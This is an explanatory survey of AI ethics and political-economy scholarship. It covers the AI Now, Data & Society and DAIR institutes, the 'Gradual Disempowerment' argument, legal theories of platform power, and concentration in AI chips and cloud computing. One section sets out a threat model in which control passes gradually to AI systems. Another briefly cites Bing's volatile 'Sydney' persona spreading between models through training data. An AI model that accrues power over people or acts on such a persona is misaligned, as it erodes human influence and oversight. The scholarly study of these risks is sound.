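# AI ethics and political economy scholarship on human disempowerment

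## The scholars, their institutes and the gradual disempowerment argument

For well over a decade, researchers in law, sociology, economics and computer science have studied how automated systems move power from some people to others, such as from warehouse workers to the firms that schedule them, or from benefit claimants to the agency whose software turns them down. Most of these researchers work outside the AI safety community, the network of people who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. In January 2025, six authors from the AI safety community published a similar-sounding argument. They argue that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces human labour and judgement. They call this gradual disempowerment.

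The terms "sociotechnical" and "political economy" recur throughout the older literature. A sociotechnical study treats a technology and the organisations, workers, laws and users that make it work as one system. If a supermarket replaced most of its cashiers with self-checkout machines, such a study would consider the attendant who now watches eight machines, the shoppers who scan their own goods unpaid, and the rule that a human must approve a sale of alcohol, as well as how often the scanners misread barcodes. Political economy is the study of how law, markets and political power shape one another and who gains. A scholar in this tradition would ask who keeps the saved wages, and why the supermarket could make the change without the cashiers' consent.

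### Four groups of scholars

Much of this work comes from a few small research institutes in the United States. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded one of them, the AI Now Institute, at New York University. The university celebrated the launch on 15 November 2017, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. Crawford is a researcher at Microsoft. Whittaker used to work at Google, where she helped organise the 2018 staff walkouts. She now heads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and remains AI Now's chief advisor. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run the institute as co-executive directors. It has operated independently since mid-2022, with funding from foundations and no corporate donations.

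The AI Now Institute's interests have moved towards the AI industry's economics and physical infrastructure. Its *Research* page lists the June 2025 report *Artificial Power*, a study of the weakening of nuclear regulation to support AI, another on "Uber for nursing", and an April 2026 toolkit for states and cities that want to halt the spread of data centres. The institute has also started holding large public events. On 19 October 2026 it co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that the rapid rollout of AI is not inevitable.

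Data & Society, an older institute, opened in 2014 with 12 fellows and a borrowed meeting room, a year after the researcher danah boyd had the idea for it. By the time boyd handed the board presidency to Charlton McIlwain of New York University, it had a staff of about forty (Data & Society, 2022). Janet Haven is still its executive director. When she was appointed, she spoke of bringing values like privacy and fairness into dialogue with the development of technology (Data & Society, 2017). She has since used stronger language. When Felicia Wong, a former head of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, joined the board, Haven said that the new strategy was to shift power away from the tech industry and "tech oligarchs", and that Wong would help deepen the institute's understanding of political economy (Data & Society, 2025). In October 2026 the Roosevelt Institute and Data & Society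 announced three residents who will study how public policy should shape investment in generative AI (Roosevelt Institute, 2026).

Data & Society's *Our Impact* describes research on Pennsylvania, where energy companies and officials are trying to attract data centres, and on people who turn to chatbots for mental health support. It also describes AI Civics, a programme that began in 2026 and helps communities influence how schools, workplaces and local governments adopt AI. Meg Young, who directs the programme, reports that many people feel "disempowered and forced into a reactive position" because nobody consults them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper with six authors, uses the same word on a much larger scale.

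Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, a year after she lost her job as co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team. DAIR states that Google fired her for raising issues of workplace discrimination; Google said she had resigned. In DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021), she promised research free of the big technology companies' influence, funded by the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and George Soros's Open Society. MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists a 2025 grant of $800,000 over nearly two years, which is small by the industry's standards. Gebru is still executive director. DAIR's fellows, who take part as researchers, have included a former Amazon delivery driver and an organiser of workers on Mechanical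 Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that AI research has become "corporate-driven and sloppy". In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), a Democracy Now! interview that followed her Right Livelihood Award, she called claims about human extinction overblown. She said that what is really happening is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

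The legal scholars mostly work in universities. Julie Cohen at Georgetown and Amy Kapczynski at Yale write about informational capitalism, an economy in which profit depends mainly on controlling data, software and networks. They also write about the legal rules that make this control possible. Danielle Citron at the University of Virginia studies what happens to due process (the right to notice of a decision, its reasons, and a fair chance to contest it) when government agencies automate their decisions.

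Critics of AI's global supply chain start with its early stages, such as mining and data labelling. Crawford belongs to this group as well as to AI Now, since her 2021 book traced AI to lithium mining and Amazon's warehouses. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that taking data from human life repeats the colonial pattern of appropriating resources, which they call data colonialism. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who works with DAIR, studies the workers who label training data.

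The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo measure how automation affects wages, employment and the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. Two other economists, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, have asked the more speculative question of what happens to incomes if machines can do nearly everything people do.

These people do not form one school. Gebru describes today's AI as faulty and unreliable, while Korinek models economies in which it could take over every human task. DAIR says AI can benefit communities if people build it deliberately and with a wide range of perspectives. The novelist Arundhati Roy, who spoke at AI Now's assembly, calls AI "capitalism's final destination". Their tactics also differ. Data & Society has supplied city IT departments with ready-made materials on adopting and evaluating AI, while AI Now tells cities how to stop data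 centres.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full argument. Its six authors are Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague, Raymond Douglas of Telic Research, Nora Ammann of the British research funder ARIA, Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting site Metaculus, David Krueger of the Mila institute in Montreal, and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto. Six months later, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) brought the argument to the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main gatherings.

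AI researchers normally speak of aligning a model, so that it does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societal systems. An economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it satisfies human wants, individual or collective. They add that this is no verdict on whether the system is just. Their argument then makes six claims:

1. Governments, economies and other large systems are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
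2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also serve people implicitly, because they cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of alignment weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than humans did.
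5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate it elsewhere. Money buys policy, for instance, and policy makes money.
6. If several systems drift together, humans will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive. The authors count that as an existential catastrophe.

The argument rests almost entirely on implicit alignment, the idea that states and markets serve people partly because they need people's work. The influence people have through their work is harder to notice than the influence they exert by voting or shopping, because no society has ever gone without it. A dictator can cancel elections but still needs people to bring in the harvest and guard the palace. "Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that states and markets have done abhorrent things, but argues that they still depended on people,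 and that those that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts with the economy. A shopper can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas keep producing it, mostly out of self-interest, and she has money to spend mainly because she also does paid work. The paper cites figures that put consumer spending at about 70% of US GDP and pay for labour at about 60%, so humans drive most of both demand and supply. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex jobs. AI could compete for the complex jobs as well. Money would then stop flowing mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. The paper describes one possible path, based on simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is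 complete.

Several pressures encourage people to replace human workers and decision-makers with AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to a rival that hands decisions to AI. Anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers of humans also face minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, which have few equivalents for AI. Expectation alone adds to the pressure. If people think a skill will soon be automated, they stop learning it and firms stop teaching it, which makes AI more necessary when it arrives.

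*Gradual Disempowerment* also applies its argument to culture, which includes beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. It treats each of these as a variant that competes to spread. Some variants help the people who carry them, while others exploit them as parasites do. Until now every variant has needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear along with it. That limit weakens once AI systems can create, select and pass on culture themselves. AI could also speed up cultural change, so that seductive and damaging ideas arrive faster than societies learn to resist them.

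The authors give "Sydney", a volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, as an early example. Users posted their exchanges with it and journalists wrote about it, so the persona entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from a different company. The harm was small, but the authors are interested that the pattern survived partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

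Finally, states have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and police forces, and write, interpret and enforce the law. Each of these needs gives citizens some power over their rulers. Soldiers can refuse an order, and a government that mistreats its soldiers' families may find nobody willing to defend it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses rentier states, whose governments live mainly on external income such as oil revenue, to illustrate what happens when a state needs its people less. Such a government has little need to tax its citizens, and untaxed citizens take less part in politics. The government can also spend the oil money on keeping key groups loyal, especially the army and the social elite, which makes it more independent of everyone else. Similarly, if AI systems produce most of the output, most of the tax revenue comes from AI profits. Schools and universities then no longer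 pay for themselves through a more productive workforce, and the government loses less by rolling back civil liberties. The comparison understates the worry, because an oil state still needs human police and clerks, while in the paper's scenario AI does much of that work as well.

The damage could stop at what the authors call relative disempowerment. People might keep their wealth, or grow richer, through shares, redistribution or a basic income, while controlling less and less of what happens. GDP would look strong. Elections would continue, though politicians might rely on AI to decide what to legislate and even to learn what the law is. The authors compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within the states around them.

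In absolute disempowerment, the worse case, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich on paper. AI-run industry might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and firms might let the supply chains for human necessities decay because other customers pay better. Laws that AI systems draft for one another could become impossible for a citizen to follow. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares the human position to that of cattle on an industrial farm. It argues that a good deal of power could pass to AI systems themselves, and not only to the small group of people who, in its view, have been the focus of the existing debate.

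Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not keep each other in check. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but these channels of influence carry harmful pressure just as well as helpful pressure. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Using one system to fix another can also shift the burden to a system that is itself under strain. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, that helps with lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue, as in a rentier state. Asking the state to protect people from harmful AI-made culture would likewise give it great power over what they see and think. The incentives to adopt AI also affect all three systems at once, so there may be no healthy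 one left to correct the others.

Humans could lose control in this way even if no AI system plotted against anyone or disobeyed, and each did exactly what its owner asked. "Gradual Disempowerment" therefore argues that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### What the argument draws on and what it leaves out

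The account of the state draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that rulers' reliance on their subjects for money and soldiers drove the growth of more responsive institutions. It also draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who observed that officials who deal with the public use considerable personal discretion in applying the rules. Automation would remove this discretion, among other things. The economic argument draws on a 2018 chapter by Korinek and Stiglitz, which distinguishes technology that replaces workers from technology that makes them more productive and considers a future in which competition from AI makes basic necessities too expensive for humans.

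The closest idea to gradual disempowerment in the literature is the accumulative risk hypothesis, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh put forward in 2024. She contrasts it with "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. On the accumulative view, smaller AI-induced harms and the erosion of economic and political structures slowly weaken a society's resilience, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh offers the idea partly to reconcile those who study present harms with those who fear extinction. Gradual disempowerment differs in that it requires no triggering event and, in its milder form, no collapse.

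The January 2025 paper leaves out most of the older literature. Its bibliography has no entries from AI Now, Data & Society or DAIR, none for Crawford, Couldry, Cohen or Kapczynski, and none for research on the workers who label data. It does cite the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt, to support a point about law becoming too complex for people to deal with directly. Among economists, it cites Korinek and Stiglitz but not Acemoglu and Restrepo. The related-work section comes closest to a critique of corporate power when it summarizes a 2021 paper by Leggett, who describes corporations as machines for obtaining a return on capital, already at odds with human welfare wherever the law that should restrain them is weak.

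## How law turns data and platforms into private power

Many small firms can now reach customers only through Amazon, Google or an app store, on terms that those companies write. This is an example of platform power, a firm's ability to set the terms on which others trade, work or speak because they must go through it. Scholars of law and political economy think this power depends partly on legal rules about who may collect data, who may keep it secret and who can sue over the damage. Judges and legislators made those rules, often recently, and could have made different ones. The usual explanation, which these scholars consider incomplete, is that a network becomes more useful as more people join, so one company ends up with nearly everyone.

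### Markets as a product of law

The argument that law creates private power predates the internet. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court treated the freedom to make contracts as a natural right that the state had to leave alone. The legal scholar Robert Hale replied in 1923 that the state was already involved in every bargain. A factory owner can tell a worker to accept low pay or leave, because the police will keep the worker away from the machines. The worker can walk out because the law forbids forced labour. The law therefore determines what each can threaten to withhold from the other.

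The Supreme Court gave up the *Lochner* approach in 1937. Kapczynski's *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020) argues that the idea behind it, that the economy is separate from politics, later came back in the language of efficiency. Lawyers and economists often call a change efficient if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. By that standard, a city should build its new park in a rich neighbourhood because residents there would pay more for it. Compensating the poorer neighbourhood is left to politicians, who may never do so.

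Around 2017 a group of mostly American legal scholars began to organise against this way of thinking, under the name "law and political economy". Amy Kapczynski co-founded the movement's blog and helps direct its project at Yale, according to The Syllabus' *Amy Kapczynski on how the law and neoliberalism changed each other*. The movement's members want to know who gains power from a legal rule, as well as how much wealth it creates.

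### Julie Cohen's account

Cohen (2019) applies this approach to technology most fully, in *Between Truth and Power*. She builds on Karl Polanyi, who described how industrial capitalism turned land, labour and money into commodities and moved trade out of local communities into markets. She argues that information is now being turned into a commodity in a similar way, and that trade is moving from markets to platforms. Unlike markets, platforms are companies with their own aims, and they have lawyers and lobbyists to pursue them.

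*Law for the Platform Economy* (Cohen, 2017) sorts the relevant rules using a scheme by the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who pointed out a century ago that the law can favour someone without giving them a right that others must respect. It can instead give them a privilege (the freedom to do something that nobody else is entitled to stop), an immunity from legal liability, or the power to change other people's obligations. This matters because platforms gained their power without ever being given a property right in personal data.

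Cohen (2018) argues in *The Biopolitical Public Domain* that the law treats personal information as a pool of raw material that anyone may collect and use. One of her main examples is the case of John Moore, a leukaemia patient. Researchers at the University of California used cells from his spleen to develop a patented cell line that was potentially worth billions of dollars. When Moore sued, the California Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the cells were not his property, though he could still sue over the lack of informed consent. The judges feared that property claims like his would destroy the incentive to do medical research.

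Kapczynski, following Cohen, points out that the human tissue in the Moore case was for sale, just not by Moore, though law students usually learn the case as a victory for the principle that such tissue is not for sale. A dissenting judge noted that the court could have adjusted any damages to reflect what each side had contributed. The majority instead gave the whole value to the people who had processed the material. Data companies make the same claim to the value of what they process when they advertise their "proprietary" analytics.

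Cohen also objects to the word "raw", because personal data has to be produced before companies can collect it. In the mid-1990s, researchers at Netscape developed the cookie, a small piece of code that lets a website recognise a visitor, for example to keep track of a shopping cart. Advertisers then used cookies to follow people from site to site, and companies designed later products to yield more of the data they could sell. She compares this to industrial farming, which grows varieties of grain that suit the machinery.

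Platforms such as Google take data from their users, then use contracts, trade secrecy and control of their own servers to stop rivals from taking it. They cannot rely on copyright, because it does not cover facts. Users must accept terms they cannot negotiate. Facebook lets advertisers target very specific groups of people but never gives them the underlying data. A contract is weaker than a property right because it normally binds only those who agree to it, but the difference hardly matters when everyone who wants the data has to go through the platform.

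Changes in the law made these tools stronger. Courts accepted agreements made by clicking a button. According to Kapczynski, a standard American definition of a trade secret from 1939 covered information that a business used continuously, such as formulas and customer lists. A 1979 model law dropped the continuous-use requirement, so even the results of a failed experiment could qualify. Congress added federal protection in 2016. Some platforms' terms forbid research into how the platform works. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made some breaches of such terms a crime, though the Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021.

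Platforms also have legal immunities. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects online companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. Its supporters saw the internet as a neutral channel for other people's speech, but courts kept applying the law after companies had begun to rank and recommend posts to keep people looking at adverts. Companies also argued that their rankings are speech, which the First Amendment protects from regulation. Cohen observes that courts have accepted both that a platform is not the publisher of the posts it promotes and that promoting them is the platform's own expression.

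Even when the law gives people a claim, they may struggle to get it heard. Platforms' terms often send disputes to private arbitration and bar customers from suing as a group, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly enforced such clauses. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Court ruled that people suing over inaccurate data must show a concrete injury, even where Congress has given them the right to sue. Companies therefore argue that data collection is an ordinary background condition that injures nobody in particular. Cohen draws on the legal scholar Marc Galanter's observation that people who go to court often can try to shape the rules as well as win the case at hand. Someone with a single privacy claim just wants to win it, while a company facing hundreds can settle the dangerous ones and fight those where a ruling would help it later.

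In Kapczynski's summary of the book, regulators came to rely on informal standards, expert networks and cost-benefit analysis. These methods were meant to make regulation faster and more flexible, but they also made it more opaque and gave companies new places to influence it. Discrimination or evasion is also harder to find when it depends on intricate decisions buried in software.

Cohen attributes these developments to the uncoordinated efforts of companies and the lawyers and lobbyists they hire. Some of the companies' later critics also helped them. In 2001 Cohen was a lead author of a brief arguing that a ban on software for defeating copy protection violated the First Amendment. Kapczynski, who campaigned against strict intellectual property law around the same time, admits that such arguments for an open internet helped the companies that now dominate it.

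### How data becomes capital

Katharina Pistor of Columbia Law School argues more generally in *The Code of Capital* (2019) that an asset such as a field, a debt or an invention becomes capital when lawyers "code" it with devices like property, collateral, trusts and corporate law. The coding puts the owner ahead of other claimants, makes that advantage last, lets the owner turn the asset into cash, and binds people who never agreed to it. Private lawyers design most of it, and the state enforces it.

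Pistor (2020) explains in *Rule by Data* that the big technology companies, unlike a farmer selling wheat, sell the same data again and again and still keep it, because their customers pay only for access. She therefore doubts that this is a market in the ordinary sense.

In *The Platform-Property Paradox*, Guggenberger (2026) explains why the usual functions of property conflict when a network is treated as property. Property normally makes owners bear the costs and enjoy the benefits of what they do, divides the world into manageable pieces, and gives people control over their own resources. On a platform, everyone who joins makes the network more valuable to everyone else. Guggenberger argues that the company captures this jointly created value because it can shut people out.

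### Kapczynski's disagreement with Zuboff

Many readers first learned about the subject from Shoshana Zuboff, a retired professor at Harvard Business School. Her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes how Google discovered in 2002 that it had more data than it needed to improve its search engine, and that it could use the rest to predict which adverts people would click. Other companies copied it. Zuboff fears these companies will go from predicting behaviour to controlling it, and calls the capacity to do so "instrumentarian power".

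Kapczynski admires Zuboff's description of the business model but thinks the evidence for behavioural control is thin. In the most significant study to find an effect, advertisers gained about one extra purchase for every 7,700 people they targeted by personality, and other researchers suspected that this estimate was too high. The study tested ordinary adverts, years before chatbots could hold a conversation with each customer, so it provides little evidence about what AI can do now. Kapczynski expected the techniques to improve.

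Kapczynski's larger complaint is that Zuboff worries about the wrong kind of power, or at least about too narrow a range of it. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* barely covers Amazon's power over its workers and sellers. It describes what surveillance does to "us", although a teenager absorbed in Instagram is in much less trouble than a disabled person whose support an automated system has cut off. Zuboff also tells approvingly of a man who came to repossess an elderly couple's car and paid off their debt himself. Kapczynski is less approving, because the couple had been choosing between medicine and car payments and kept the car through luck.

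The disagreement affects which remedies one would choose. Zuboff presents the Apple of the iPod era as good capitalism because it served its customers instead of harvesting their data. By her standard, an AI company that charged a subscription and showed no adverts would be mostly harmless, but by Kapczynski's it could still be harmful as a monopoly whose customers and workers had to accept whatever terms it set. Zuboff also describes the data business as lawless, which Kapczynski considers a serious mistake because it hides the rules a legislature could change.

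### Why individual consent fails

The remedy privacy law offers people is to refuse data collection. For much of the platforms' history, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer regulator, accepted data collection whenever a company gave notice and obtained consent, however long the privacy statement. Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that better consent forms cannot fix this approach, because data about one person is also information about others.

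Suppose 20,000 people use a sleep-tracking app and agree to let a disability insurer study their data. Of the 2,000 who are regularly awake at 3 a.m., 12% make a claim for depression within a year, compared with 4% of the other 18,000. Ben has never used the app, but he applies for a policy at 3 a.m., so the insurer's software puts him in the high-risk group and quotes him a higher price. He has disclosed nothing about his health, and he may be a night nurse who sleeps soundly every afternoon.

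Ben had no chance to refuse, because the insurer learned the pattern from other people. None of those people could have protected him either. If Anna, one of the 240, withdraws her data, the rate in her group falls from 12% to 11.96%, and Ben's price stays the same. Paying Anna for her data would not help, since her record is worth almost nothing by itself and Ben would still bear the cost. Removing her name would not help either, because the insurer never needed to know who she was.

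Viljoen calls the relation between Anna and the app vertical and the relation between Anna and Ben horizontal. Privacy law deals almost entirely with the vertical relation, while much of the money and harm comes from the horizontal one. She would still allow inferences about one person from another's data, since doctors also learn from one patient how to treat the next, but she wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of a population's data are legitimate. This is difficult because the 18,000 good sleepers might vote for a rule that lowered their own prices and raised Ben's.

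### Protection from voters, and the men who benefit

A legislature could in principle rewrite most of the rules discussed so far, including Section 230. Kapczynski describes legal developments that make this harder. She borrows the historian Quinn Slobodian's term "encasement" for the use of law to protect markets from democratic majorities.

The Supreme Court decided in 1984 that a trade secret can be property, so a government that reveals one may have to pay for it. In 2002 a federal appeals court used this reasoning to strike down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to tell the state what was in their cigarettes. Kapczynski predicted that technology companies would make the same argument about their data and algorithms. Elon Musk's company xAI did so at the end of 2025, when it challenged a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training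 data.

Companies can also use free speech law as a defence against regulation. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of individual doctors' prescriptions in their marketing. Some courts have also treated software as speech. If all code were speech, Kapczynski notes, Volkswagen could have objected on constitutional grounds to writing a patch for the diesel cars it had designed to break emissions limits. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbot as protected speech at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide.

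Trade agreements can remove a choice from national politics. Canada, for example, required companies to keep some sensitive data, such as health information, on local servers, where its own law was easier to enforce. The revised North American trade agreement of 2019 forbids such requirements for companies doing business in Canada.

These protections belong to companies, but in some cases one person controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta with a much smaller share of the stock, because American corporate law lets a company issue shares with extra votes. Cohen's 2025 essay *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* argues that theories of digital power have paid too little attention to such personal control. By oligarchy she means extreme concentrations of wealth that their holders use to gain and protect lasting personal advantage. In her account, a few very rich men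 dominate the largest platform companies and have steered the development of technology to fit their own beliefs. Her earlier work explained how firms shape legal institutions. The essay suggests that the owners' personal convictions also matter, and that the pursuit of profit may not explain them.

### How much the law explains

The legal account explains the most where the technology stays the same and the rule changes. US health privacy law restricts the use of records that identify a patient but allows companies to trade the same records once the identifying details are removed. A large market in these de-identified records has developed. Two former Google employees founded Flatiron Health in 2012 to pool patients' records for research, and the drug company Roche bought it six years later for $1.9 billion. The technology does not explain why patients and doctors, who produced the records,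 have no say in such sales.

Kapczynski's account is weaker at explaining why one company usually dominates. She cites figures from 2018 and 2019 that put Google's share of searches at 89% in the United States and about 92% worldwide. If American law had created Google's dominance, we would expect its share to be smaller in places with stricter privacy rules. She would presumably reply that contract and trade secrecy work in much the same way almost everywhere. That is fair, but it also means that we cannot learn much about how important those rules are by comparing countries. She accepts that information markets may tend to concentrate anyway, because digital products are expensive to create and cheap to copy, and because networks gain value as they grow.

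The claim that law produced an outcome can also become true by definition. In Hohfeld's scheme, even the absence of a rule is a legal arrangement, because it leaves people free to act. Law then contributes to every outcome, so saying "law made this" explains very little. The claim becomes useful when someone can name a realistic alternative rule and say what it would have changed. Compulsory disclosure to independent researchers easily meets this test, because it would let them check how a platform ranks its own products. Individual ownership of data mostly fails it, as Anna and Ben show. The account may also fit AI companies less well than it fits Facebook, since they depend heavily on chips and cloud computing as well as data.

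Economists complain instead that these scholars say little about how much people like the products. In a 2019 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various free services. The median user wanted about $48 to go without Facebook for a month, and more than $17,000 to go without search engines for a year. Section 230 also protects Wikipedia and small forums that could not afford to defend many lawsuits.

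Such figures can mislead when people use a product mainly because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that American students wanted roughly $50 to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others stayed, but on average would have paid to have everyone leave, themselves included. This problem does not apply to search engines, which would be useful even if no one else used them. Their benefits are real and large, though Google may still have too much power.

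### What this means for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues, who set out the gradual disempowerment argument, expect people to lose influence mainly because institutions will stop needing their work. But platforms gained their legal protections while they still depended heavily on people. Users supplied nearly all the posts, searches and clicks, and drivers and warehouse staff did the physical work. This dependence gave people little say over the rules, because a platform needs its users collectively but can easily do without any one of them.

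Users have occasionally acted together, though in one case the platform companies did much of the organising. When Congress was about to pass a law against online piracy that would have burdened the platforms, the companies used their own sites to mobilise the public, and Congress dropped the bill. Cohen cites this as a sign of the companies' new political strength. The campaign worked because many users agreed with the companies, and it is hard to imagine the same companies using their home pages to campaign for stricter data laws.

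Control over institutions can weaken well before machines replace human labour. If AI reduces workers' bargaining power, governments will want to inspect AI systems, compel disclosure and restrict what companies do with data. They will then face property claims, speech claims and trade agreements that predate the problem. Judges can still overrule the decisions that support these claims, and governments can renegotiate the treaties. But people watching wages and employment would have had little warning of this loss of control. Between the *Sorrell* decision in 2011 and the North American trade agreement in 2019, US unemployment fell from about 9% to below 4%.

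## How control of computing, cloud services and distribution concentrates

The companies that grew up under these legal rules now own much of what a new AI company needs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the data centres where many developers train their models. Google and Microsoft also control phones, browsers and office software through which people might find a new product. Brennan, Kak and Myers West argue in *Artificial Power* (2025) that these assets will let a handful of firms profit whether AI booms or fails.

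The claim is better supported in some parts of the industry than in others. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers, from bottom to top: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that relies on a model, which runs on a cloud company's servers, which need chips. A firm that dominates a lower layer can therefore squeeze the firms in every layer above it.

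### Chips and data centres

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. Narechania and Sitaraman cite estimates from 2023 that it held 80% to 95% of the market for graphics chips used in AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, and only Samsung could make anything similar at the time. Their factories depend on ASML, a Dutch firm that is the only maker of the machines that print the smallest circuits and charges up to $200 million for each. A new chip designer would have to compete with Nvidia for TSMC's factory time, then persuade programmers to rewrite code written for Nvidia's software.

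Nvidia's own customers have made the most progress in competing with it. Google and Amazon design chips for their data centres, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power was a little over 60%. Control of chips is therefore less concentrated than it was, but this does little for start-ups because they now have to rent Google's chips instead of Nvidia's.

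Data centres are expensive too. Brennan and colleagues put the initial cost of a 100-megawatt facility at up to $1.4 billion, and report that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend $300 billion on data centres in 2025. One newcomer, CoreWeave, rents out Nvidia chips and went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue within two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. But it relied on heavy debt, an investment from Nvidia and a few very large customers, above all Microsoft, which is also a competitor.

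### Cloud companies and the labs they fund

AI labs need more computing power than they can afford, and cloud companies want both customers and a stake in whatever the labs invent. If a cloud company invests $1 billion in a lab on condition that the lab spends $700 million of it on the company's servers, most of the money comes back as revenue, and the company keeps its stake. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on their backers' cloud services.

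Brennan and colleagues write that Microsoft gave OpenAI computing power at a steep discount and got 20% of OpenAI's revenue and commitments to buy billions of dollars of cloud services. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, though Microsoft gave up its right to bid first for OpenAI's computing contracts. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owned about 14% of it in early 2025. Smaller deals get less attention, but Tech Policy Press' *Big Cloud Is Building Power Via Pervasive Investments* uses data from the investment database Crunchbase to argue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have built up influence through many of them.

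Research by the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, found that the three companies use opaque prices, charge customers different amounts for the same service and make it needlessly difficult to switch providers (summarised in The Nation, 2025).

The cloud companies' investments can also be seen more favourably, as having paid for much of the competition in AI models. Google was well ahead in AI research in the late 2010s, and OpenAI could hardly have challenged it without Microsoft's money. Anthropic has two rival backers, so neither can easily dictate to it. The investments also ensure that the cloud companies earn something from whichever developer wins.

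### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. It is the sum of the squares of every firm's market share in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. A monopolist scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred firms with 1% each score 100. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

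Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts Amazon at 29%, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13% of worldwide cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025. Over the following year, Google gained three percentage points and Amazon lost three, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Microsoft also lost some share, but if we leave it at 20%, the three contribute 26² + 20² + 16² = 1,332 to the index, down from 1,410 a year earlier. The other firms would add less than 200 even if they had 5% each. The cloud market is therefore below the official threshold, and its index has fallen slightly.

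Chips are a different matter. With 80% of the market, Nvidia alone would contribute 6,400, and even at 60% it would contribute 3,600.

The cloud figure probably understates concentration. It covers all cloud services, including basic data storage, and the market for very large AI training runs has fewer suppliers. The index is also calculated as if firms were independent rivals, although Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic. Haranas reports that Anthropic has just entered the top ten cloud providers, along with Elon Musk's SpaceX. Amazon and Google therefore benefit from some of Anthropic's success even as it competes with them.

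### Competition between models, and what openness changes

The case for concentration is weakest for AI models. The OECD finds that models have kept improving while prices have fallen and different companies have repeatedly taken the lead. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI each spent time at the top of LMArena, a popular ranking based on users' votes. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in less than two years, which would be unusual under a monopoly.

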